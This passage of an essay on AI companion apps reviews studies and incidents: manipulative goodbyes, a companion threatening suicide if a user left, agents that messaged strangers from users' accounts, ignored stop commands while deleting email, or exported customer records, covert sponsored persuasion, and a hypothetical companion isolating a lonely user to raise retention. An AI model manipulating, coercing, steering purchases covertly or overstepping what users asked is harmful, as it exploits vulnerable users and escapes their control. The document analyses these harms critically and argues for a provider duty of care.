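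The most common tactic, used in about a third of these replies, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon, which is fairly mild and something many people say to their friends. About 13% of the replies were coercive, with the character refusing to let the user go. The researchers chose popular characters at random on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, and a character may be possessive because somebody wrote it that way. The audit shows what users encounter, but not whether a company planned these tactics or arrived at them through A/B testing.

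To measure the effect, the researchers had 1,161 American adults talk to a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Jessie answered with one of six replies, and people could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 other adults only read one of these exchanges, imagined that they used the app, and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

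| Reply to the goodbye | Extra time | Extra messages | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plain farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |
| "You're just going to leave?" | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Grabs the user's arm and refuses to let go | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |

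Every tactic kept people in the conversation longer than a plain farewell did. Enjoyment did not explain the extra time. Curiosity explained some of it for the last reply, and anger helped explain why people sent more messages. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that had continued and found that three quarters of the people had repeated that they were leaving. Many were polite, including one who answered Jessie's arm-grabbing message by offering to talk again "after 8:00 pm EST".

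The promise of one more thing worked best and did not make people any more eager to quit. Its advantage was that people had to stay to hear what Jessie hadn't yet said. In a third experiment, with 1,160 people, it worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen, so it doesn't need an established bond.

The extra time was only about a minute, after one conversation with a stranger. Nobody has tested the effect of a companion someone loves doing this every night.

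### Leaving for good, and being called back

For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had begun a romantic relationship with an AI between the ages of 18 and 25. Thirteen also shared extracts from their chats. The participants used companion apps such as Replika, Character.AI and Kindroid, and general assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude.

The users' companions often ended a message with another question, even when the conversation had naturally ended. Some also sought care from users. When one man said he was tired of studying, his companion asked whether he would stop talking to it once his life got better, and he began to ask what was worrying it. A woman who had finished her exams and decided to delete her app had second thoughts after the farewell conversation. Another woman tried to break up with a Character.AI companion that had become insulting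 and controlling, and it replied that it would kill itself if she left. She knew it wasn't a person, but the experience left her scared to try another AI relationship.

Chen and Hiniker say such behaviour is designed to hold on to users, and they call it a new kind of deceptive design that exploits people's urge to look after relationships. The extracts are good evidence that companions behave this way, but weaker evidence that companies designed them to. Another user created the character that threatened suicide, basing it on a mentally ill character in a book, and a language model can pick up clinginess from the romantic fiction in its training data. The origin makes little difference to the woman reading the message, but it matters more when deciding what to fix, because a company can remove a tactic it wrote into the instructions much more easily than one the model learned in training.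 In either case, a company that measures retention has little reason to look for such tactics.

Companies plan some of the messages that bring people back. In July 2025, Business Insider reported on leaked guidelines for a Meta project called Omni, in which contractors helped train characters made in the company's AI Studio to message users first. According to the documents, the project aimed to improve re-engagement and retention. A character could follow up within 14 days of a conversation if the user had sent it at least five messages, but had to stop if the user ignored the first follow-up. Meta confirmed that it was testing the feature.

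Those rules protect people who tried a character once and lost interest. But the threshold is only five messages, and someone trying to give up a companion has probably sent thousands. While one of the women Chen and Hiniker interviewed was visiting her boyfriend, her companion sent her notifications asking why she was with somebody else.

### Does use track value?

Companies have a reasonable defence of engagement metrics. People mostly keep using things that are worth their time, dissatisfied subscribers cancel, and a firm that manipulates its customers gets a bad reputation. If all this is true, version B will eventually do worse in the market.

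Some of the evidence supports the view that engagement can rise when a chatbot serves its users better. Chai kept more users by sending replies that people didn't want replaced. As engagement with Meta's characters rose, unnecessary refusals fell from over 20% of replies to under 5% in tests on user conversations. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), 24 people solved problems with two chatbots and felt more engaged in the task with the less sycophantic one.

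But people can also use a companion more without getting more value from it. People stayed longer because of Jessie's tactics and didn't enjoy the extra time. Some people in Kirk and colleagues' trial came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, and a retention figure would reflect only how much they wanted it. Retention is a better guide than session length, but it doesn't distinguish users who are happy to stay from dependent users who find it too painful to leave.

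The argument from reputation works best when a tactic is obvious and many people see it at once. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update within days, after a public outcry. Subtler tactics are harder to punish because people have to notice them first. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, only 7 of the 24 participants could describe a difference between the chatbots that related to sycophancy. In the experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, people thought a farewell that promised one more thing was more manipulative than a plain one, but they were no more inclined to quit or to warn others. A company that tests tactics on both engagement and complaints would end up using such farewells.

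Some users notice the flattery and pull back. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), which analyses online discussions, describes people who decided to use chatbots only for practical tasks, and many who thought the flattery was deliberately meant to keep them using the product. One wrote that the flattery does you no good, but "out of loneliness, you begin accepting it". This is a serious problem for the defence, because the people with the most reason to leave may be the least able to. Concern for reputation can also push a company the wrong way, as when protests led OpenAI to restore GPT-4o.

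So the defence holds fairly well for the average user and for crude tactics. It is weakest for a small group of lonely or dependent people, who may also be among a companion's most loyal customers.

### Advertising, subscriptions and commission

How strongly a company is tempted depends partly on how it earns money. If it sells advertising, its revenue rises with the number of adverts people see, so every extra minute of use brings in money and version B pays for itself immediately. Knowing more about users also makes the adverts more valuable, which gives the company a reason to encourage them to confide.

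Under a flat subscription, an extra minute of chat uses computing power but brings in no revenue, so the provider's ideal customer pays every month and seldom logs in. The provider has no direct reason to delay a goodbye, though it has a strong reason to prevent cancellations. Attachment is very effective at preventing them, as with the teenager who kept renewing because losing access felt unbearable. Selling unlimited chat or fuller memory as an upgrade restores part of the incentive to make people want more.

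The available evidence doesn't show whether the advertising or the subscription model is worse. In the farewell audit, PolyBuzz and Talkie carried adverts and had the highest rates of tactics to keep users from leaving, but Chai also carried adverts and had the lowest rate of the five apps that used such tactics. Replika and Character.AI had no adverts and fell in between. The audit covered only six apps, which differ in many other ways, so it can't isolate the effect of the business model. ChatGPT also had no adverts in April 2025 and relied largely on subscriptions, yet return rates reportedly guided its development. People who come back every day are probably more likely to start paying, and a growing audience impresses investors whatever the business model.

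Commission on purchases matters more now that companions can shop. The provider earns a share of what the user spends, so it gains from sales rather than long conversations. This would discourage some bad behaviour, such as lying about failed bookings. The chatbot in Williams and colleagues' experiment learned to do this because users rewarded it for good news, but a failed booking earns no commission, so a company paid that way would soon investigate the missing income.

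Earning commission on purchases would encourage different behaviour. In OpenAI's example of a dot that notices a price drop, the user gets $300 back on a television. If the television had cost $1,000 and the provider took 3%, claiming that refund would cut its commission from $30 to $21. The provider would earn more if the companion didn't mention the price drop, or if it suggested buying a treat after a bad week. The user's trust makes such a suggestion more persuasive, and the memory store can show when she is most likely to agree.

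None of these studies tested a companion that earns commission. If such a companion manipulated its users, the usual warning signs might not appear, because a companion that is good at selling needs only a short conversation.

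## What changes when the companion can act

Almost all the companions studied so far could only talk, but a companion that earns commission has to be able to buy things. Tools change the relationship in four ways. The companion can make contact first, and its actions can affect people other than the user. It also holds money, credentials and private data, and the user finds it hard to manage practical tasks without it.

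The most direct evidence comes from Feng and colleagues, who studied twelve open-source projects and ten women who had built their own companions. The researchers chose the projects from 93 that qualified, looking for companions and assistants that used similar parts for different purposes. For each project they recorded how it handled memory, identity, contact, background activity and outside actions, and whether code or only a prompt enforced its limits. Nine of the ten women had a companion that could message first, and nine had one that could act on files, services or devices. Seven used a timer to wake the model, and five had set it up to monitor them or their surroundings.

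### Making contact first

Suppose a user doesn't open the app all afternoon. In pulse, one of the companions, a periodic "heartbeat" prompts the model to choose whether to explore, create something, get in touch or rest. Even if the model picks rest, the program saves a short note about the afternoon and includes it in later prompts, so the companion can talk about its day. Sentient, an assistant, can use the same time to merge duplicate records, resolve contradictions and perhaps update its description of the user. The user may then notice that the replies have changed without knowing why.

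Miru, another companion, gives the absence an emotional meaning. According to its prompt, silence may signal restraint, and a long absence may signal coldness. While the app runs, the program also adjusts its estimates of the user's and the character's moods as the gap grows. In contrast, the assistants mostly used gaps for maintenance.

The assistants and companions also had different reasons for sending a message. Sentient uses a model to judge whether a suggestion is worth the interruption, and GAIA, another assistant, acts unprompted only on explicit reminders and tracked tasks. Miru's prompt lists a long silence as a reason to send a light greeting, and the companion N.E.K.O invites people to play small games. A user can dismiss a needless reminder as unhelpful, but a message that only says "thinking of you" isn't meant to be useful. Feng and colleagues suggest that declining such a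 message may feel like rebuffing someone.

Some of the programs can block or delay messages. Sentient holds notifications during quiet hours, N.E.K.O pauses contact after a goodbye, and Miru checks whether the user has been active recently. GAIA relies on its prompt to keep a mistaken background run from messaging the user. An add-on called dylan-heartbeat sends whatever the model writes to the user's phone unless the model outputs a specific marker meaning "do nothing". It may therefore send unwanted messages even when it is working as designed, whereas an unwanted message from Sentient means that the developer's checks missed a case.

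The systems varied just as much in how they handled a user's refusal. In N.E.K.O, declining a game lengthens the wait before the next invitation. In Leon, an assistant, a model classifies the user's reply, and the program makes similar suggestions less often if the reply is classified as a refusal. "Maybe later" might or might not be. GAIA's prompt includes an instruction not to repeat an offer that the user has declined. Miru saves the user's reaction in its record of the relationship, where it can keep affecting the companion's behavior. The researchers found no code that shows this record to the user.

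The systems also differ in what they save as a memory. GAIA's prompt accepts only the user's own statements as evidence about the user, so that the assistant's guesses aren't recorded as facts. The companion Miru stores the model's impressions, and another companion, Psycheros, prompts the model to select moments for their emotional tone and importance to the relationship. Deleted records often remain in storage. Pulse and GAIA keep outdated facts beside the new ones, and Leon hides deleted records for a time before removing them. In the memory component Ombre Brain, memories gradually move to an archive unless they are important, intense or often recalled. A quarrel the user would like to forget may therefore stay in active memory longer than a detail she wanted kept.

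Because the researchers only read the programs' code, they can't say how often Miru's greetings reach anyone or whether GAIA's model follows its prompt. They also chose the projects to contrast with one another, not to be a representative sample.

The interviews show how a companion's unprompted activity can feel to the person who arranged it. One woman had mentioned in passing that she regretted not attending a certain school. Later a timer woke her companion, and it searched the school's website. She took this as an attempt to find out what had once drawn her there, and it moved her deeply. She knew she had programmed it to wake, but she said "what he wanted to do was something he decided at that moment". Another woman said she knew that AI had no consciousness, yet her companion felt more like a being with a soul when it could express itself more.

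Feng and colleagues conclude that people perceive autonomy where the program leaves a choice to the model. This perception makes it harder to tell who is responsible for an action. The developer wrote the program, the user set the timer and the model chose the search, but the user may experience the result as the companion's own decision. That is harmless when the result is a school website, but if the companion had spent her savings, "he decided" would not adequately explain who was responsible.

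### Acting on other people

The same woman went to great trouble to connect an email tool so that her companion could write to pen pals. Forwarding the letters herself would have been easier, but she wanted the companion's mail to be private, even from her. It used the tool only a few times, but she didn't regret the work. Her decision makes sense as respect for a partner. But the letters went to real people through an account she had connected, and if one had upset somebody, she might not have known.

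Another woman rarely interfered with the diaries and wishes her companion wrote. But when it disclosed her occupation in a forum post, she asked it to delete and revise what it had written. After that it generally consulted her, though it's unclear from the interview whether any code made it do so.

Commercial agents can fail in similar ways even when the user has no bond with them. *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) describes how Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator, let Muse sell a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Within a day, Muse had accepted an offer and given the buyer Robb's home address. The buyer arrived late at night, when Robb was out, and Muse sent a message from his account saying, "Yep, I'm here!" Robb only found out afterwards. Meta says that Muse checks with its user before sending an email or buying something,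 but those checks would not cover a chat message that sends a stranger to the user's home.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, collected failures of this kind on a larger scale. From 3,754 records in two public databases of AI incidents, they kept 695 in which a deployed agent had failed a person who was using or encountering it. They defined "agent" broadly enough to include companion chatbots and voice assistants. After reading the source reports, they sorted the failures into twelve types, allowing an incident to count under several, and coded each incident by autonomy. Low autonomy meant that the user was involved at every step, and high autonomy meant that the agent made and carried out decisions itself while people only delegated, approved or watched.

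| Type of failure | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| **During the interaction** | | |
| People don't know it is an AI, or what its role is | 63 | 25 |
| They can't tell where information came from | 184 | 40 |
| They can't see what it is doing | 19 | 19 |
| They can't easily pause or restrict it | 45 | 36 |
| It goes beyond what they asked | 170 | 91 |
| **When something goes wrong** | | |
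| Nobody notices the error in time | 114 | 38 |
| They see the error but have no time to stop it | 6 | 54 |
| They try to stop it or hand over to a human, and fail | 25 | 17 |
| They can't undo or repair the result | 22 | 20 |
| **Over time** | | |
| Its behaviour drifts | 43 | 13 |
| Old permissions spread to new activities | 16 | 28 |
| People become emotionally or mentally dependent | 49 | 5 |

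All twelve types occurred at both levels, but they took different forms. Replika continued making sexual advances after users rejected them, but that failure stayed within a conversation. When an agent built on OpenClaw, open-source software that people run on their own computers, began mass-deleting a Meta employee's email, the stop commands she sent from her phone had no effect. By the time she reached her computer and ended the process, it had permanently deleted more than 200 emails. Another agent, exploring a gym's booking system, removed a different member from a waiting list and could not restore their place. That member had never dealt with the agent or its user.

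The counts reflect what journalists and volunteers reported, so they don't measure how common each failure is. Most high-autonomy incidents are also recent, so it's hard to separate the effect of autonomy from the effects of newer products. Since two thirds of the incidents involved low autonomy, the categories may describe conversational systems better than ones that act. Still, the incidents illustrate what could go wrong when a companion writes to a user's friends. A user can close the app if the companion is cruel to her, but closing it won't undo a cruel message the companion has sent to a friend in her name.

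### Holding money, credentials and private data

One of the women Feng and colleagues interviewed let her companion order takeaway food. It had to ask her for confirmation at the end, but "otherwise, he can act freely". She expected to discuss changes to its code or abilities in advance and was content to review routine activity afterwards. Another woman set a limit only after an accident. Her companion had modified files on her computer and broken its own messaging connection, so she enforced the limit by changing its permissions to read-only.

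*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that OpenClaw, an agent that does errands, requires account credentials, local files, keys for paid services and plug-ins written by other people. These make it a prime target for attackers, who may not need to exploit a software flaw. In one incident that Wang and colleagues collected, a financial firm's agent exported 45,000 customer records after someone phrased the request as routine administration.

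A companion may store a long record of what its user fears, regrets and wants, which an ordinary errand agent lacks. If the companion can also act, the same login would give access to both that record and the user's accounts. A thief with the password could empty an account, then use the record to work out which message would persuade the owner to hand over the rest. The sources here don't report any such theft.

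Much of the data also belongs to other people. Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* examined an earlier OpenAI agent that could search a user's email and calendar, and asked what happens to the data of the user's family and employer. OpenAI's answer largely left the trade-off to the user, who could decide which accounts to connect, but she can't consent for the other people whose information is in them.

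*Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), an evaluation of several companion apps, found that all of them used in-app currencies, which obscure how much real money a person has spent and tend to leave a small balance in the account. One app, Linky, let people spend its currency on random draws for cards of varying rarity. Users still had to make these purchases themselves, but a companion with a wallet could make them for the user, within whatever limits the provider and the user had set.

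### Does attachment make people spend or permit more?

No published experiment seems to have tested whether attachment to an agentic companion makes people follow its recommendations, spend more or give it wider permissions. The closest studies each cover part of the question.

The best evidence on purchases comes from an experiment that did not involve attachment. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose an e-book to keep, using either an ordinary search page or a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored.

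| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot that displayed sponsored books first | 26.8% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them covertly | 40.7% |

Replacing a search page with a chatbot made no clear difference to how often people chose a sponsored book, but telling the chatbot to persuade nearly tripled those choices. Warning people beforehand had little effect. Without a warning, only 22% of people who talked to the openly persuasive chatbot noticed any bias, compared with 15% for the covert one. People in every group were about equally likely to keep their book when offered a dollar instead, so those who were persuaded don't seem to have valued their choice any less. Once the researchers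 explained what had happened, the share who kept the book was about 5 percentage points lower in the persuasion groups.

The experiment shows that affection isn't necessary. It can't tell us what affection adds, because the choice was free and nobody had known the chatbot for longer than the shopping task. People may also spend more. ProMarket describes another experiment in which those who took shopping advice from conversational AI tended to do so without getting better products.

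Michigan State University's *Why consumers connect with AI influencers* describes research in which people who felt a stronger social connection to an AI influencer were also more inclined to buy what it promoted. This was an association, measured immediately after an endorsement, and people who like a product may warm to whoever is selling it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, cites a more directly relevant case, in which a companion app used a chatbot to sell services to people who had formed romantic attachments to it, or to collect their personal data. According to the review, the evidence so far identifies plausible risks.

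There is even less evidence about permissions. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) cites earlier findings that human-like names, faces and conversation increase trust, and that people are more willing to let a human-like agent make decisions such as investments. Someone who trusts an agent more will probably connect more accounts to it, but trusting its judgement is different from giving it a bank card. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) points out that most research on trust concerns systems that recommend or inform. When an agent sends an email, the user also has to judge whether it should have sent anything.

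Some studies cover agents that can act, but not users' attachment to them. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) summarises one in which 248 people used an agent for everyday tasks such as booking flights and making payments. Their trust depended on the quality of the agent's plan and on how involved they were in carrying it out.

The interviews suggest that attachment can make users either more or less willing to extend a companion's permissions. One woman's companion told her that her system prompt was too controlling, "as if I were writing an instruction manual for him". She deleted much of the prompt at its strong suggestion, but kept the right to step in when its tools or memory went wrong. The woman with the email tool refused to give her companion a camera, even one that kept all its images on her own machine, because "I still want to look my best in front of my partner." But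 she said she might consider a camera that pointed somewhere else if the companion asked strongly enough.

A fairly simple experiment could help settle this. Researchers could assign people to a warm or a cold model for a month, as Kirk and colleagues did, then ask everyone to connect a calendar and set a spending limit. If people with the warm model were more likely to connect a calendar or set higher limits, the model's warmth would be the reason.

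### Becoming hard to do without

People can rely heavily on an agent without loving it. *Your AI agent will run your errands* (MK, 2026) describes Danny John Kurian, an IT consultant in Bengaluru who kept throwing out food he had forgotten he owned. He is building an agent to track what is in his kitchen, and other parts of the same system summarise his email and vacuum his rooms. If the system broke down, he would have more chores and would probably waste more food.

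When a companion can act for its users, they can come to rely on it for practical help as well as emotional support. Research reviewed in *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) suggests that people often find companions reliable for both. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) adds that companions can make people want to protect and comfort them as well as seek comfort from them. A user thinking of leaving may then expect to lose a confidant, feel guilty about abandoning it and spend a week reconnecting accounts.

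Combining companionship with practical tasks also makes it harder for users to cut down on conversation. If the widower from the earlier example decides to stop his nightly conversations, but the same companion reminds him to take his tablets and pays his gas bill, he still has to open the app, where it greets him by name. Researchers would have trouble measuring his dependence from daily use, because he might be unable to bear giving up the conversations or might only be using the app for practical tasks.

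In the interviews, emotional attachment sometimes helped women tolerate practical failures, but those failures could also weaken the attachment. Faults in timers and tools annoyed one woman, but "it doesn't really affect the relationship". Another was hurt when her companion forgot things, even though she knew these were engineering problems, and she repaired the relationship by redesigning the system with it. A third lost patience with repeated errors in choosing tools and moved much of her conversation from Claude to GPT. A fourth put her companion aside for a time after its personality seemed to change and repairs failed. These women had built their own systems and could change or replace parts, which most customers of a company can't do.

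The incident records contain little about dependency on companions that can act. Of the 54 cases that Wang and colleagues classed as dependency, 49 involved low autonomy. One involved a 14-year-old boy who became intensely attached to a Character.AI companion and died by suicide in 2024. The researchers say that repeated conversation is enough to produce emotional dependency, even when the AI has no power to act.

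The five high-autonomy cases involved people relying on a machine's judgement. In one, a Tesla driver had used Autopilot for months and praised it in videos. On his last journey, the system was on for 37 minutes, and his hands were on the wheel for only 25 seconds of that time. He had stopped supervising a system that nearly always worked. Similarly, a person who has approved two hundred sensible requests from a companion may not look closely at the next one.

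### A lonely user with a full set of tools

The changes above could reinforce one another. Suppose Paul, who is 45, has divorced and moved to a town where he knows hardly anyone. He has a warm AI companion that manages his calendar, messages and wallet, and its provider trains the model on whether users are still active after 30 days. The story below is invented, but the table marks which steps research has documented and which are inferences.

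| Step | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Paul talks to the companion in the evenings and feels less lonely. | Documented | Short experiments found relief from loneliness. |
| 2. After a month he wants AI company more than he did. | Documented, but small | In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, warm models raised this intention by about 6 points out of 100. |
| 3. He connects his calendar, messages and wallet. | Documented that people do this; inferred that attachment encourages it | The women whom Feng and colleagues interviewed gave their companions tools, but nobody has tested the effect of attachment. |
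| 4. Training favours whatever keeps his evenings free for the companion. | Inferred | Models in simulations learned to exploit susceptible users for approval, but not for retention. |
| 5. A colleague invites him to a quiz on Thursday. The companion remarks that he has sounded tired and offers to decline. | Inferred | Companion apps press users to stay when they say goodbye, but no study has tested one that handles invitations. |
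| 6. Paul approves, and the companion sends his apologies. | Documented that agents send messages; inferred that he would agree | Muse wrote to a buyer from its user's account. |
| 7. On Thursday it suggests a takeaway and a better subscription, and he approves both. | Inferred | Salvi and colleagues showed that a chatbot can steer a purchase, though not through attachment. |
| 8. After a few refusals the colleague stops asking. | Inferred | No study has followed the friends of people with agentic companions. |
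| 9. Paul thinks about leaving, but the companion now runs his week. | Emotional part documented; practical part inferred | Users have described paying to keep a relationship, but not yet to keep one that also does their errands. |

Most of the worry depends on steps 4 and 5. There is already some evidence that a companion can come between a user and her family in conversation. Chen and Hiniker report that when one woman's parents opposed her going to a concert, her companion told her they might not understand how precious it was to her. Some people would call that kind, and it is much milder than a policy of clearing someone's evenings.

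Rewarding retention need not lead to step 4 either. If Paul goes to the quiz, enjoys it and gives the companion some of the credit, he may keep his subscription for years. Training would then favour accepting the invitation. But training favours whichever behaviour retains more users like Paul over the 30 days that the provider measures, and isolation may increase retention sooner than friendship does.

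A story with this many steps can also seem more likely than it is. Four of the steps are wholly inferred. If each had a 70% chance of happening once the earlier ones had, all four would happen to about 24% of users (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). The 70% is made up, and the true figures could be far lower.

If it did happen, asking Paul for permission would not prevent it, because he approves every message and payment and each one is reasonable by itself. He would have to look back over two months to see that he had stayed in every Thursday.

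### How tools could help

The same tools could make Paul less dependent. A companion that only talks can tell him to see more people, which he probably knows already, but one with access to his calendar can see that Thursday is free, draft a reply to the colleague, look up the bus and remind him to leave at seven. Small tasks like these may be what keeps someone who is lonely and low from going out when he wants to. Namvarpour and colleagues analysed posts in which teenagers describe using companions to rehearse for relationships, and a companion with tools could also help them act on what they rehearsed.

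Some indirect evidence supports this. Some of the people who talked to Day acted on its suggestions. And if seeing less of other people explains the lower wellbeing of heavy Character.AI users, a companion that arranged more time with friends should remove much of the harm. *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections* (Petrova, 2026) describes research that found better mental health alongside possible damage to real-world relationships. An agent that protected those relationships might preserve the benefit without the damage, but no trial has tested one.

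*Combodied Agents* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging personal agents by what their users can understand, decide, do and sustain over time, and explicitly rejects engagement and dependence as measures of success. Under this proposal, an agent could take over routine tasks that are easy to reverse, but might explain itself, ask for consent or bring in another person when it deals with health or emotional support. The proposal has no results yet, but giving companions tools would make some of these outcomes easier to measure. With a user's permission, the provider of a companion that manages her calls and calendar could find out whether she has stopped phoning her sister.

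Having a companion maintain a user's friendships also has drawbacks. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* cites research in which people felt less ownership of published text that AI had written for them, and suggests that delegating an activity can take away some of its value even when the result is good. If a user's companion remembers Ana's birthday, picks the present and writes the card, Ana gets a present but may learn little about whether her friend was thinking of her. Booking a table for the two of them seems safer, since they still talk to each other at dinner.

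Actions also leave clearer evidence than conversation does. A transcript can show that the companion said "you sound tired", but people can disagree about whether that was concern or manipulation. Sent messages, cancelled bookings and card payments are easier to count, and the restaurant and the bank keep their own records, which the provider can't edit. If Paul's sister helped him look through his sent mail, she could see that he had refused seven invitations in two months and that the companion had drafted every reply. The woman who let her companion order takeaway already reviewed its activity this way.

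Investigators are becoming interested in the records that AI agents leave. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) is a forensic analysis of OpenClaw, which connects messaging apps, lasting memory, files and tools through a central program. Because people host OpenClaw themselves, some of its records may be on a computer they control. The fullest record of a commercial companion's activity is likely to be on the provider's servers.

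A log helps only if somebody reads it in time. The financial firm's agent logged its export of customer records only after the data had left, and the woman with the email tool had chosen not to read the letters. A log of actions also misses what the companion failed to do. If it summarised Paul's messages each morning and left out the quiz, the only evidence would be an unanswered invitation in his inbox, because the companion would not have sent a refusal.

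## The argument for a duty of care, and the objections

Nobody at the company in Paul's story decides to isolate him, and he approves every message and payment himself. If he ends up alone anyway, whether the company has failed in what it owed him depends on what kind of duty it has.

### Five duties that are easy to confuse

A duty of care is an obligation to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm to particular people. A driver owes one to the cyclist in front, even though they have never met and the driver has promised nothing. A driver who takes reasonable care and still hits the cyclist has not breached it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It’s Time for Accountability* (2026) calls for a law that would impose such a duty on chatbot companies to protect minors in the design, development and daily operation of their chatbots.

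| Duty | What it requires | How a companion's provider might breach it |
|---|---|---|
| Product safety | The product is not unreasonably dangerous and carries adequate warnings | Selling a companion that encourages self-harm in ordinary use |
| Duty of care | Reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm | Ignoring signs in its records that some users are becoming dependent |
| Professional duty | The skill of a competent member of the profession | Offering a companion as a therapist that can't recognise a suicidal patient |
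| Duty of loyalty | Not putting one's own interests ahead of the other person's | Training the companion to delay goodbyes because this raises retention |
| Fiduciary duty | Loyalty, usually along with care, good faith and candour | Hiding a commission on what the companion buys |

A duty of loyalty differs from a duty of care because it can be breached even when nobody is hurt. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, gives the example of a trustee who puts trust money into a business she personally profits from. Even if the investment does well, she has been disloyal, because her own interest influenced the decision.

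Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, applied these ideas to technology companies. Under his proposal, as summarised by Khan and Pozen in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), companies such as Facebook and Google would owe their users duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty, as doctors do to their patients and lawyers to their clients. Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog concentrated on loyalty. In *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021), they argued that companies trusted with people's data should not use it, or design their products, in ways that conflict with those people's best interests.

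### The argument

The case for a duty of care has four premises:

1. The provider controls how the companion behaves.
2. The provider can foresee that some users will come to harm.
3. Users rely on the companion in ways the provider invites.
4. The provider could take reasonable precautions.

People who control a danger to others should take reasonable steps to reduce it, so if the premises are true, the provider owes its users a duty of care. Control, foreseeable harm and available precautions would be enough to give a kettle manufacturer a similar duty. Users' reliance on the companion makes the provider's duty a continuing one, because they keep returning to a product the provider can still change.

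### Control over the companion

Users do much of the designing. When a Character.AI companion threatened to kill itself if a woman left, it was playing a character that another user had written. Companies also can't predict everything a language model will output, so it can seem unfair to blame the provider for a reply it didn't write or expect.

A provider can control a companion without choosing each reply. Lange (2026), in *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction*, points out that the provider sets the limits within which the user and the model interact, and can change those limits overnight, as Luka did with Replika. The user can't stop the change or hold anyone accountable for it within the conversation. Someone whose friend turns cold can ask the friend what happened, but a user who complains to a Replika about an update doesn't reach the people responsible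 for it.

Several companies may share control, as when a small firm builds its app on a larger firm's model. Lange proposes that each company answer for the part it controls, such as setting the training objectives or monitoring users. By the same reasoning, Character.AI would be less to blame for the first threat made by a user-written character than for leaving the character unchanged after complaints.

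### Foreseeing harm when the evidence is weak

A company might reasonably argue that it can't be expected to foresee a harm that researchers haven't established. Trials of light use have found no lasting harm, and nobody has shown that heavy use makes people lonely. Fraser and colleagues accept that the suicides and psychotic episodes reported after long chatbot use do not show that chatbots generally cause such outcomes.

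One answer is that a trial can miss a rare harm. If a companion seriously harms one user in 10,000, a trial with 1,000 users would include 0.1 cases on average, while an app with 10 million users would harm 1,000 people. Fraser and colleagues treat the reported deaths as sentinel events, which show how a harm could come about even when its frequency is still unknown. The cases share several features, including intense emotional exchanges, reinforcement of delusional beliefs, and the lack of any effective interruption or referral to a person who could help.

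Some risks are obvious without any research. *Stealing Hearts, and Data* (Browning, 2026) describes the death of Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old retired chef in New Jersey who had suffered bouts of confusion since a stroke. A Meta chatbot called "Big sis Billie" repeatedly assured him it was a real woman, invited him to visit and gave him an address. He fell on his way to catch a train to New York and died three days later. Lawyers could dispute whether the chatbot caused his death, but anyone could have foreseen that some people would believe a chatbot that insisted it was human.

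To win compensation, a family normally has to show that the companion contributed to a particular injury or death. Precautions can be justified without that kind of proof, though weak evidence limits what the duty can require. Such evidence supports monitoring and inexpensive design changes much better than it supports a ban.

Lange argues that care includes a duty to investigate, so a provider that could find out whether users are coming to harm, and doesn't look, is already in breach. But looking means having staff or software read very private conversations, which Lange acknowledges gives the provider more power over the user. Investigating would also be difficult if the company can't see the conversations, as with the version of Muse that Meta has planned. Lange judges such a design by the company's reason for choosing it. Protecting privacy legitimately limits what the provider has to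 know, but a company that chooses the design to avoid knowing is evading its duty. In practice a company could have both reasons, and outsiders would struggle to tell which one led to the design.

### A product or a relationship?

Companies can reply that they sell software. Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, considers the objection that a chatbot is a tool, and nobody expects loyalty from a hammer or a stove. Users accept the terms of service and generally know that they are talking to a program. On this view, the company is not responsible for the feelings they develop about it.

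Erickson answers that the duty would fall on the company, not the software, and that a stove does not act as a personal adviser on every part of someone's life. Lange compares the provider to a financial adviser who spends months winning a client's trust and learning about her fears and her family. The adviser can't escape responsibility by saying that he never formally promised her anything, or by pointing to a disclaimer in the contract. A firm that wrote his scripts to produce this trust, and profits from it, is responsible too. The provider isn't excused by users knowing that the companion is artificial, since the companion's memory and warmth encourage them to expect commitment anyway.

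This reply works well for Replika, which Luka sells as a friend. It is less clear how far the reply extends to general assistants. Lange thinks the provider of an assistant becomes a fiduciary once someone has used it for months, customised it and trusted it with personal information. That test would cover many people who use ChatGPT mostly for work emails. A narrower test would be whether the provider knows, or could easily find out, that a person is using the assistant as a confidant.

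The objection that a companion is just a product works, at most, against more demanding duties such as loyalty. Its provider would still owe users a duty of care. Kettle manufacturers, for example, have no personal relationship with their customers but still have to take care that the kettles don't electrocute them.

### What caution costs

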